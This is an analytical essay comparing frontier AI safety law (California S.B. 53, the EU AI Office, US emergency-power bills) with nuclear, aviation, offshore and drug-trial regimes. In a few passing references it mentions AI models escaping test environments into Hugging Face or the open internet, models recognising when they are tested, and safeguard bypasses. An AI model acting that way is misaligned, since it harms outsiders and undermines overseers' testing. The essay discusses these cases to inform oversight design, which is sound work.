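S.B. 1047's percentage-based fines would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A late compliance statement would not have led to such a fine, though the Attorney General could have asked a court for an order. The $100 million figure is realistic for the example developer, whose pre-training takes 24,000 chips about 70 days. That is 40 million chip-hours, which would cost about $100 million at $2.50 an hour. Reinforcement learning would add about $50 million if it cost the same per operation.

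California's maximum fine looks small compared with the revenue the model could bring in. If the model brings in $1 billion a year, or about $2.7 million a day, a $3 million fine is little more than one day's sales. S.B. 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents and avoid false statements, but its penalty section covers only large developers.

### Who can stop a model

The only penalties in S.B. 53 are fines. A company could pay one and keep selling the model.

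The EU's AI Office has had much stronger powers since August 2, 2026. According to Christoph, the office can first demand documents, then evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts, and then require the company to fix the problem. In the most serious cases, it can restrict sale of the model, withdraw it or recall it. During talks, the company can offer commitments, which the European Commission can make binding instead of taking further action. The Commission calls these talks its "first tool of choice" and will use its formal powers where talks aren't enough.

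The office may not have the staff to do this quickly. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported in July that the office had 145 people in six teams, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more.

In the United States, several proposals would let the federal government stop a model, but none has become law. Under the FRONTIER Act, which has the most detailed procedure, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order against a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That order would lapse on day 45, so if the developer applied for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, five days would remain to issue a final order. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable. Breaking either order could cost $10 million a day, and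 wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

A separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers and require developers to be able to slow down or shut off their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The November 19 outline of the SAFE AI Act also includes a power that the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes as "targeted emergency authority" for a serious and immediate danger.

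As described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the Senate draft of September 2026 goes further because it isn't limited to emergencies. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. The company could then challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

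Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, would give the government less power. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that the bill would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that critics said it would let companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government would have to prove such a risk in court before acting.

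Under the Senate draft, a blocked model would presumably stay off the market while the company sued, whereas under Anthropic's draft, the model would presumably stay on the market while the government sued. Anthropic's version protects companies better against a hasty or political decision, but it is badly suited to an emergency. The FRONTIER Act is a reasonable compromise, since its order takes effect at once but expires unless the Secretary can justify it.

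None of the emergency powers would help in the example developer's case, because a model that adds 0.74 successful attacks a year, most of which cut off a city's water for an hour, is probably not an imminent catastrophe. Only the AI Office, or perhaps the government under the Senate draft, could keep the model off the market.

### The June 2026 export-control order

Federal export controls have already led to the suspension of two models, without any of these bills. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government applied the controls to it and to Claude Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI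 Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI.

The government began easing the order in late June, when it let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and access returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration had worried that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a safeguard bypass is.

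The episode shows that the government can act fast, but export controls are poorly suited to the purpose. A law about foreigners shut out American customers too, and the company had to negotiate with the administration to restore access. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the June order, because officials could have cited some other national security ground.

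### Compliance so far

The first public accusation under S.B. 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to *Regulatory Storm Clouds Gather Over OpenAI's Latest Release* (2026), OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk, and the dispute was about whether it had the safeguards that rating called for. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

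S.B. 53 doesn't prescribe safeguards for any rating, so whether OpenAI broke the law depends on the wording of its own plan. Good faith might not help the company, because the law's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not failures to follow the plan. Only California's Attorney General can bring the case. No fine or lawsuit under S.B. 53 seems to have become public by early December 2026, so the accusation remains untested.

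In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (August 4, 2026), a group of state attorneys general also threatened "decisive action" over the Hugging Face intrusion, accusing OpenAI of running an experimental model "without reasonable controls or oversight". S.B. 53 didn't clearly require a report of the incident, so officials may have to rely on older, more general laws.

There is no public sign that the AI Office has issued a fine or a withdrawal order either. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained to Soares that Europe had met the intrusion with "silence". But four months without a fine is not strong evidence of weakness. Christoph notes that the Commission opened cases against large platforms within months of gaining similar powers under the Digital Services Act, but fined nobody in the first year. Politics may slow the Commission this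 time, since President Trump had just threatened to make the EU pay for an €890 million fine on Google under a different law.

Employees may be the most likely to discover a breach. In California, a large developer must give staff who manage serious risks an anonymous way to report violations internally, give monthly updates to whoever reported one, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. These staff can also report to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. Kodama and Chen point out that every employee in California has some protection for reporting a breach of S.B. 53 to the authorities, including a breach of the company's own plan.

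Companies kept their earlier voluntary promises unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it. The study measured what companies had disclosed, so a company with good security that said nothing about it would also score zero. The promise to publish a safety plan, made in Seoul in 2024, is easier to check. Stelling and colleagues found 12 published plans in 2025, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had probably not kept that promise.

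### The incentive to promise less

Companies have a reason to promise little when they write the plans that bind them, but California's fines are too small to make it a strong one. If the example developer saw a 10% chance of breaking its limit in a given year, the expected fine for one violation would be at most $100,000 in California, compared with $6 million under the EU's maximum. Raising California's fines without also setting minimum standards could therefore weaken the plans.

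Defenders of this approach have three replies. One is that the plans are public, so customers, journalists and competitors can all see a weak one. This has had some effect, since the Midas Project's complaint and Zhu's comparison of successive plans both depended on public access. But most of the changes Zhu traced made the plans weaker, so publicity exposes such changes more reliably than it prevents them.

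Another reply is that the law sets minimum contents. California requires companies to address ten topics, so a company can't leave out internal use altogether, for example, but it can cover it in one vague sentence. The EU Code's measurable tiers limit such vagueness better, and the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements might too.

The duty to justify material changes is the weakest of the three, because the justification doesn't have to convince anyone. When Anthropic dropped its original promise to pause, the reasons it published would easily have satisfied S.B. 53. Pressure from competitors probably explains the change, since the policy was voluntary and Anthropic had no fines to fear. A justification is still useful to critics, who can answer a stated reason more easily than an unexplained deletion.

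*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes an independent body with legal power to set standards and enforce them, possibly by requiring licenses before release. California may be moving partly in that direction. Its recommendations of November 18, 2026, which are not yet law, call for baseline standards set by the state, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

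A smaller change would address the worst form of the problem, in which a company weakens its plan because a finished model has failed to meet it. The law could let a weaker plan apply only to models whose training begins after the company publishes that plan. With this rule in place in September 2027, the example developer could still have raised its limit to 1, but only for its next model.

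## How product-safety regimes handle the same task

*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* require an oil company in British waters to send the regulator a version of its safety document that clearly marks any material change, usually at least three months ahead. The change has no effect until the regulator accepts it, whereas a developer in California can loosen its safety plan and announce the change a month later. Offshore oil is one of several industries in which companies have long had to write down how they will prevent disasters, so there has been time to see where the paperwork fails.

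### Four regimes from design to use

Manufacturers put a CE mark on toys, lifts, machines and many other products before selling them in the European Union. *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) is the template for the laws behind the mark. Each law states "essential requirements" and leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write. A product that meets such a standard is presumed to meet the matching requirements. The manufacturer assesses the product, compiles a technical file and signs a declaration of conformity. By signing, the manufacturer takes full responsibility for the product's compliance. For riskier products, the law may also require a check by a notified body, an organization approved by a national government for this work.

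The EU leaves the assessment to manufacturers because they know most about how they design and build their products. The same is true of AI developers, which is a fair reason to let them do the testing but not to let them decide what counts as passing. The AI Act requires a CE mark for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but not for general-purpose models.

In the United States, an aircraft maker applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, which approves a design. The application needs only a three-view drawing and whatever preliminary data is available, according to the rules reprinted in ARSA's *Regulatory Compliance Training* (2026), a trade association's study pack. Before the FAA issues the certificate, the maker must show that the design meets every applicable requirement and certify that it has complied.

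Nuclear reactors need approval much earlier. Under Part 50 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules, a company generally needs a permit before it starts construction. To get one, it submits a preliminary safety analysis report with its early design, safety margins and emergency plans. To run the reactor, it must submit a final report and obtain an operating license. The applicant or an authorized officer signs each application under oath or affirmation.

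Britain's offshore safety regime followed the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, in which an oil platform exploded and 167 people died. The operator of a new production platform first sends the regulator a design notification, early enough to act on any comments the regulator makes within three months. It also has an independent verifier examine the parts that could cause or prevent a major accident. At least six months before production starts, it sends a safety case showing that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and will control the risks. The platform may not operate until the regulator accepts the safety case.

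| Regime | Written before building or training | Written before sale, operation or release | Who signs | Who can refuse in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU CE marking | No general filing | Technical file and declaration of conformity | Manufacturer | Notified body, for some riskier products |
| US aircraft | Application with drawing and preliminary data, but no approval needed to build a prototype | Evidence of compliance and certifying statement | Applicant | FAA |
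| US nuclear, Part 50 | Preliminary safety report | Final safety report | Applicant or authorized officer, under oath or affirmation | NRC, at both stages |
| British offshore production | Design notification and verification scheme | Safety case, with a statement that safety-critical parts are suitable | Operator makes the statement | Regulator, which comments on the design and must accept the safety case |
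| S.B. 1047 (vetoed) | Safety plan | Risk assessment; compliance statement up to 30 days after release | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | Nobody |
| S.B. 53 (in force) | Safety plan, except for a newcomer's first run | Model report | No officer's signature required | Nobody |
| EU Code (voluntary) | Safety plan, due soon after notice to the Commission | Model Report | No signature required | Nobody, though the AI Office can act afterwards |

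The AI texts are closest to the lightest form of CE marking, in which the manufacturer assesses its own product and officials can step in only later. But a CE manufacturer must meet requirements written by somebody else. Under the 2008 Decision, these should be precise enough for compliance to be assessed even where no standard exists. S.B. 53's ten topics for a safety plan would not pass that test, because a company can address all ten without limiting any risk.

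### What the two nuclear reports add

The preliminary and final nuclear reports are the closest match for the safety plan and the model report. They also suggest an answer to developers who say they can't write a useful plan before training because they don't know what the model will be able to do. A reactor company can submit its preliminary report with safety questions still open, but the report must list the safety features that need research, describe that research, and give a schedule for settling each question before construction ends. The final report must then show that the company has settled those questions.

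The example developer could have written an entry like this in its plan of 1 April 2027:

> We do not know how often attackers will share a way past our safeguards, or how fast we could close it. The head of red-teaming will report on both by 31 August. We will not release the model until our estimate, including shared methods, is below 0.5 extra successful attacks a year.

The company would then have planned for this problem in April instead of finding it three weeks before release.

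Under section 50.35, as reproduced by FindLaw, a construction permit doesn't mean that the NRC has approved the safety of any design feature unless the company asked for that approval and the permit includes it. The company builds knowing that it may not get a license to operate the reactor. That works for reactors because a half-built one has no fuel and can't melt down. A half-trained model can already do harm if someone steals or uses it, so the first AI document has to cover security and internal use in full.

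Under the nuclear rules, a company can also get permission to do limited early work, such as laying foundations, before it has a full permit. When officials later decide on the permit, they may not consider what that work cost, and the company must have a plan to restore the site if they refuse. The example developer will have spent about $150 million on training by the time it tests its finished model, and nothing in S.B. 53 stops that spending from influencing the release decision.

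The US is loosening nuclear licensing. In July, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed letting companies start some site work under a general license once it had accepted their application for review (NRC, 2026). In October, it finalized a rule that lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration reactors if they identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Adding that condition would improve the EU Code's exemption for models "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, because developers would have to list the differences, whereas now they only need to be unaware of any that matter.

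In November, the NRC also narrowed its independent advisory committee's work to novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). But a new optional set of rules for advanced reactors still requires the two reports, a preliminary one for a construction permit (eCFR, *Contents of applications for construction permits; technical information*) and a final one for an operating license.

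### What the aircraft rules add

Section 21.20 of the aviation rules is the closest equivalent to S.B. 1047's compliance statement. The applicant must give the FAA "a statement certifying that the applicant has complied with the applicable requirements". It must also show the FAA how it established compliance, so the FAA can check the claim before making its decision. S.B. 1047 would have let developers submit their statement up to a month after release. Unlike S.B. 1047, section 21.20 doesn't specify which officer must sign or require the signer to explain how they checked compliance.

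Two other aviation rules would be useful for AI. One applies when an aircraft has a novel or unusual feature that the existing standards don't fit. The FAA then writes "special conditions" for that feature through public rulemaking, and these must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing standards. An AI regulator could do the same when a model gained, say, the ability to run for weeks without supervision. But the FAA can require an equivalent level of safety only because it has already established one for ordinary aircraft.

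The other rule requires an applicant to show, before official flight tests, that the aircraft meets the structural requirements and has completed the necessary ground inspections and tests (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). A similar rule requiring AI developers to check the test environment before putting a model in it would be cheap to follow and might have prevented some of the 2026 intrusions during hacking tests.

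### What gives a declaration its meaning

A declaration is most valuable when someone outside the company could prove it false. This usually requires an agreed standard, a test that others can repeat, a defined use for the product, and consequences for the company if the declaration is wrong.

Nuclear regulation has an example of an agreed standard. The applicant must assume that the reactor's core releases radioactive material, then show that a person who spent any two hours at the edge of the exclusion area would receive a radiation dose of no more than 25 rem. The applicant and the NRC can dispute the calculation but not the limit. The example developer, by contrast, chose its own limit of 0.5 successful attacks a year.

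Frontier AI has few agreed standards of this kind. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, lets an auditor certify that a company has a system for managing its AI, but it doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be. The AI Act lets developers rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard exists, and none seems to have appeared for the most capable general-purpose models by early December 2026. The minimum requirements in the FRONTIER Act and California's recommended baseline standards are still proposals. China has a national standard with pass marks, but these mostly cover unacceptable content.

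Part of the difficulty is that AI may improve too quickly for fixed standards. An aircraft generally has to meet the standards in force when its maker applies for certification, and an application for a large airliner stays valid for five years. If the length of task that AI models can complete kept doubling every four months, it would double 15 times in those five years, growing more than 30,000-fold. A fixed pass mark for hacking ability would be useless long before then. A standard could instead specify how to run a test, how many attempts to allow and what to record, and let the tasks be updated every few months.

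AI testing does better on repeatability. A second team can rebuild a hacking test and get a similar score. When the example developer's second team did this, the model solved seven tasks instead of six. But some recent AI models can recognize when they are being tested, a problem that two laboratories don't face when they break samples of the same steel.

Defining the product's use is harder for frontier AI. Aircraft have operating limits, and reactors have technical specifications. The British rules for mobile drilling rigs come closest to covering a general-purpose product, because owners must identify the major hazards of every operation the rig can perform. But a rig can do only a few dozen things, and nobody can list everything a frontier model can do. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that safety engineering needs a defined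 operating domain and that claims about a general-purpose model are hard to assess without one. Developers can narrow the domain somewhat by restricting access. They have far less to prove in a safety case for a model that only vetted security teams may use, through the company's own service, than in one for a model with published weights.

Under EU product law, a manufacturer that sells a defective product may already have to compensate the people it injures, even if it wasn't negligent. A new EU directive extends this to software, including AI, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It will help most where a defect injures someone directly. In the water scenario, a victim would have to show that the model was defective and that criminals succeeded because of it, which would be difficult if the criminals were never caught. Offshore operators have another reason to follow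 an accepted safety case, because failing to do so can be a crime.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

All of these safeguards existed for airliners when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had approved the first MAX on March 8, 2017, as an amendment to an existing certificate, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). That model was the twelfth derivative of the 737. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) already required a statement certifying compliance for amended certificates, so Boeing had to make one for the MAX.

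In both accidents, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and react within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing later made the software several times more powerful without fully redoing the safety analysis.

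House investigators blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (summarized in House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, but reviews by aviation authorities criticized many of the same things. Delegation was a large part of the problem. The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf because it doesn't have enough specialists to check everything. Boeing paid the employees who did this work at the company, and some of them knew about safety concerns and didn't pass them on to the FAA.

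Congress still lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees, but a law it passed in December 2020 requires, among other things, that the agency approve each of those employees and that manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems. An AI regulator that relied on developers' staff in the same way should at least choose those people itself and be able to talk to them without their managers present.

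The crashes also show that liability has limits as a deterrent. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, reported that the crashes had cost Boeing billions of dollars. A company can have strong financial reasons to avoid a disaster and still convince itself that one won't happen.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked during or after mid-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), an official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

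The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for over 30 years, so they used the safety case to document what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, without making this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work when it should not have. BAE Systems, QinetiQ and the defence ministry's project team all had reasons to want the job finished.

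The same could easily happen with AI. A developer whose last three models caused no disaster will find it natural to assume that the fourth is safe, although it may be able to do things the others couldn't. Haddon-Cave recommended making safety cases shorter and easier to understand, and renaming them "risk cases". The name matters because someone who has to write a risk case will at least be looking for risks.

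A reader can crudely check any safety case by counting its open questions. If the example developer's report lists 50 hazards and 35 of them are unresolved, the quality of the arguments about the other 15 hardly matters.

### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a CE mark, many filled with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, and a court convicted the founder in 2013.

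Breast implants were risky enough to need a notified body, and PIP had hired the German organization TÜV Rheinland. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never had the implants tested or examined the company's business records, which would have shown purchases of the wrong silicone. The court held that the law in force at the time imposed no general duty to carry out these checks or make unannounced visits, though a notified body had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply.

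Simple checks could have caught the fraud. If even half the implants contained the wrong gel, testing five at random would have had about a 97% chance of finding at least one. EU law now requires notified bodies for medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples.

An AI company could do something similar by giving evaluators a safer version of the model than the one it sells. An auditor can guard against this by buying access under another name, sending the same few hundred requests to both versions, and comparing the answers. Neither the Illinois Act nor the FRONTIER Act clearly requires auditors to do this, and an auditor who only reads the company's records would miss the switch.

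### Whether offshore safety cases reduced accidents

British waters have not seen another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since safety cases became compulsory in the 1990s. This is encouraging but weak evidence that they work. Companies began drilling there in the mid-1960s, so there had been one such disaster in about 24 years. If the risk had stayed the same, there would still have been about a 25% chance of no such disaster in the 33 years from 1993 to 2026.

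More frequent events, such as gas leaks, give researchers more data, and reported leaks fell over the following decades. But any effect of the safety case is hard to separate from other changes. Britain introduced new rules on fire, emergencies and platform management in 1995, soon after the first safety cases, and oil and gas production fell after about 2000. Companies also had strong reasons to be more careful after 167 deaths.

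The regulator's inspections suggest that an accepted safety case isn't enough to ensure safety. Between 2004 and 2007, the Health and Safety Executive inspected nearly 100 installations, all of which needed an accepted safety case, and found wide variation in how well companies maintained safety-critical equipment. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, found little careful research on whether safety cases work. Most of the papers she looked at explained how to write one or gave the author's opinion.

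So the argument for offshore safety cases rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, plus a good safety record that has several possible explanations. That seems enough to justify trying safety cases for AI, but not enough to treat an accepted one as proof that a model is safe.

### The argument over copying these regimes

Supporters of safety cases for AI like them because they don't depend on detailed standards. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should have to show that their systems are safe enough, and that a safety case lets them choose the evidence as methods improve. This flexibility suits the current state of AI testing better than a fixed list of pass marks would. Safety cases also give the work to the developers, who know the model best.

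Leveson objects that people asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The example developer made this mistake when it estimated 0.2 extra attacks a year, and it corrected the figure only by asking how its safeguards might fail together. Leveson would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. A regulator could reduce the bias by requiring a second document from a separate team paid to write the best case against release.

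Steinzor (2011), in *Lessons from the North Sea*, opposed bringing the British offshore system to the United States, partly because it depends on well-funded inspectors who can judge each company's arguments. That dependence is a serious problem for AI, because a few of the largest developers could probably each assign more people to writing a safety case than the EU's AI Office has working on AI safety. A regulator that can't follow the argument will end up checking only whether the document has the required sections.

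A different weakness of the CE model is its reliance on private standards bodies. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, pointed out that these bodies would make many of the important decisions under the Act, although they have little experience with fundamental rights and are hard for the public to influence. Their committees, made up largely of company employees, can agree on how to test a lift cable, but they are poorly suited to settling political questions, such as how many extra attacks on water supplies a year are acceptable.

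Developers would object most strongly to the delay. If the example developer had to submit a safety case six months before release and finished it on 24 September 2027, it couldn't release the model until 24 March 2028. If the length of the tasks that leading models can handle doubles every four months, it would almost triple during the wait. A competitor outside the regime might also take the developer's customers in that time. The offshore regulator can accept a shorter period, and an AI regulator would have to do so routinely.

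The offshore design notification would cause much less delay. If the example developer sent its plan to a regulator on 1 March 2027, when it committed to the project, the regulator's comments would be due by 1 June. Pre-training could go ahead in the meantime, as long as security was already in place. The company would have the comments two weeks before reinforcement learning began and four months before release, when changing a test or a limit is still easy.

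## How clinical-trial rules handle the same task

A drug company also has to plan for safety before anyone knows what its product will do to people. In the United States, it sends its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in an investigational new drug application (IND) and may not give the drug to anyone in a trial until the application takes effect. eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* reproduces the rules.

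### From application to approval

An IND starts with a signed cover sheet. In it, the company, or "sponsor", promises not to start early, to have an ethics board review every study, and to follow the other regulations. The company also names the people who will monitor the trials and review safety information. The promises cover what the company will do, whereas S.B. 1047's compliance statement would have covered what a company had already done.

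The rest of the application includes:

- a general plan for the next year, with the kinds of trials, the estimated number of patients and any serious risks that earlier studies suggest
- a brochure that tells the doctors running the trials about the drug's known effects and possible side effects
- a protocol for each study, which sets out who can take part, the doses, what the doctors will measure and how they will limit the risks
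- details of how the sponsor makes the drug
- results from animal and laboratory tests
- any earlier human experience with the drug, including countries where a company withdrew it for safety reasons.

The sponsor must also name the people who concluded from the animal and laboratory tests that a human trial would be reasonably safe, and give their qualifications. S.B. 53 doesn't require a developer to name the people who concluded that a model is reasonably safe, but AI laws could easily copy the clinical-trial rule.

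The IND takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the FDA allows an earlier start or imposes a "clinical hold", which is an order to delay or suspend a study. If the sponsor hears nothing in that time, it may begin without explicit approval. The FDA can impose a hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, the doctors are unqualified, the brochure is misleading, or the application has too little information to assess the risks. It can also stop a later-stage study whose design clearly can't meet its aims. Once the sponsor has sent a complete response to a hold, the FDA has 30 days to answer, but the sponsor must wait for permission even if the FDA is late.

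An ethics board, called an institutional review board, must separately approve each study. It has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution.

Trials then usually proceed in three phases. Phase 1 generally involves 20 to 80 people and looks mainly at side effects and how the body handles the drug. Phase 2 tests the drug on up to several hundred patients with the disease, and Phase 3 on several hundred to several thousand. The sponsor then applies to the FDA for approval to sell the drug. Until the FDA approves it, the sponsor may not market the drug or promote it as safe or effective. The sponsor may charge trial participants only with the FDA's permission, and only enough to cover its direct costs.

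### Matching the steps to AI

| Drug trials | Closest step for an AI model | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trial protocol | Safety plan | A protocol covers one study of a drug, while a safety plan covers all of a company's frontier models and their many uses |
| Animal tests | Tests in an isolated environment | A model can break out of a test and harm outsiders |
| First human dose | First internal use | Volunteers give informed consent, but people outside the company never agreed to the risk from a model |
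| Three phases | Staged release | Trial patients are fairly similar to later patients, but vetted customers are not similar to criminals |
| Safety reports | Incident reports | Doctors examine volunteers on a schedule, but a developer may never learn what somebody did with a model's help |
| Approval for a stated use | Release decision | A general-purpose model has no single stated use |

Because of the mismatch in the row on staged release, a developer can learn more from such a release about accidents than about deliberate misuse. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the sponsor can be confident that it is rare in similar patients. If the example developer gave its model to 3,000 vetted customers for a month and saw no misuse, it would learn very little about criminals, because the vetting is meant to keep them out. It would learn more about accidents, such as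 a model attacking the wrong computer during a permitted task.

The deadlines for reporting harm are similar. A drug sponsor has 15 days to report most serious and unexpected reactions, or seven if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. California gives AI developers 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. But the threshold for a drug report is much lower. A sponsor must report such a reaction if there is some evidence that the drug caused it, and must also report laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk. California's law probably didn't cover the test in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but a similar rule for AI would have. Drug sponsors also have a duty to look for problems, since they must promptly review safety information from any source.

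The drug rules on contractors would also be useful for AI. A sponsor can transfer its duties to a contractor only in writing, and it keeps any duty that it doesn't list. The FDA can act directly against a contractor that neglects the duties it accepted. Anthropic's models reached the real internet during exercises that an outside partner had built. Under a rule like this, either the partner or Anthropic would have had a clear legal duty to check the connection.

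### Waiting for an answer

S.B. 53 lets a developer proceed once it has published its documents, whereas a drug sponsor must wait 30 days without an FDA hold before starting a trial and later needs approval to sell the drug.

The first wait wouldn't have delayed the example developer. If it had filed its safety plan on 1 March 2027, when it committed to the project, the 30 days would have ended on 31 March, the day before training began. A second wait would have delayed internal use by 13 days. The company finished its first round of tests on 10 September, so its engineers couldn't have started using the model until 10 October, instead of 27 September.

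Requiring approval before sale would take far longer than a 30-day wait. The FDA usually aims to act on a standard drug application about ten months after it accepts the filing. On that schedule, a model that was ready on 24 September 2027 would go on sale in late July 2028. If the model would have brought in $1 billion a year, the company would lose or postpone more than $800 million in sales, compared with about $82 million for a 30-day wait.

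Under the drug rules, a sponsor that wants to make a trial riskier, for example by raising the dose, must first send the change to the FDA and get the ethics board's approval. It may make a change at once only to remove an apparent immediate danger to volunteers. California's 30-day rule for announcing changes applies whether a change strengthens or weakens the plan. A better rule would let companies tighten their plans immediately but loosen them only after giving notice.

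### The TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat leukemia and autoimmune diseases. Two received a placebo, and the other six soon developed multiple organ failure and needed intensive care. All six survived, but some have permanent injuries, according to *Living in LALA land?*, a later review of antibody research.

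TeGenero had approval from the British and German regulators. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and that the company gave the men one five-hundredth of that dose. Inspectors later found lapses at the clinic, including an incomplete medical record and a doctor without enough training. BioWorld reported that the inspectors didn't believe any of these lapses was likely to have contributed to the injuries, so better paperwork would probably not have protected the men.

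The 500-fold margin gave little protection because tests in monkeys poorly predicted how humans would react. Scientists later suggested that the drug's target is present on different immune cells in the two species. AI developers can likewise underestimate a model's danger if their tests leave out the conditions that make the model dangerous.

How the clinic ran the trial also mattered. TeGenero's brochure had mentioned that the reaction that occurred, a massive release of the proteins immune cells use as signals, was possible, but the staff were not ready to recognize and treat it. They also gave all six men the drug within a short time, and the first man was already ill when the sixth received his dose.

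Britain's regulator responded by requiring extra expert opinion before it authorized similar trials, according to BioWorld. An expert group led by Gordon Duff then made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). One was to give the first dose to a single person and wait for any reaction before treating the next (Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*). Applied Clinical Trials reported that the group also wanted independent scientists to advise on high-risk trials before regulators approved them.

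The European Medicines Agency's current *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), a revision of a 2007 guideline, tells sponsors to estimate the smallest dose that would have any biological effect in people and the largest dose that did no harm in animals. Sponsors should set in advance the maximum exposure and the largest permitted increase between doses. Normally, only one person in each group receives the drug at first. Sponsors may not repeat a dose that has triggered a rule for stopping further increases.

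The example developer could easily have followed the one-person rule. On 20 September it could have let one small team use the model, without giving the model access to the internet or the company's main code, and read the logs for a week before anyone else started. It should have set the model's level of access for that team by estimating the least access the model would need to do any damage. Starting with the access that seemed safe in tests and reducing it slightly would repeat TeGenero's mistake.

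The 2007 guideline didn't prevent every such disaster. A rule to wait works only if someone checks on the first person before dosing continues. In January 2016, a drug trial in Rennes, France, killed one volunteer and injured others. Staff had given the rest of his group another dose the morning after he went to hospital.

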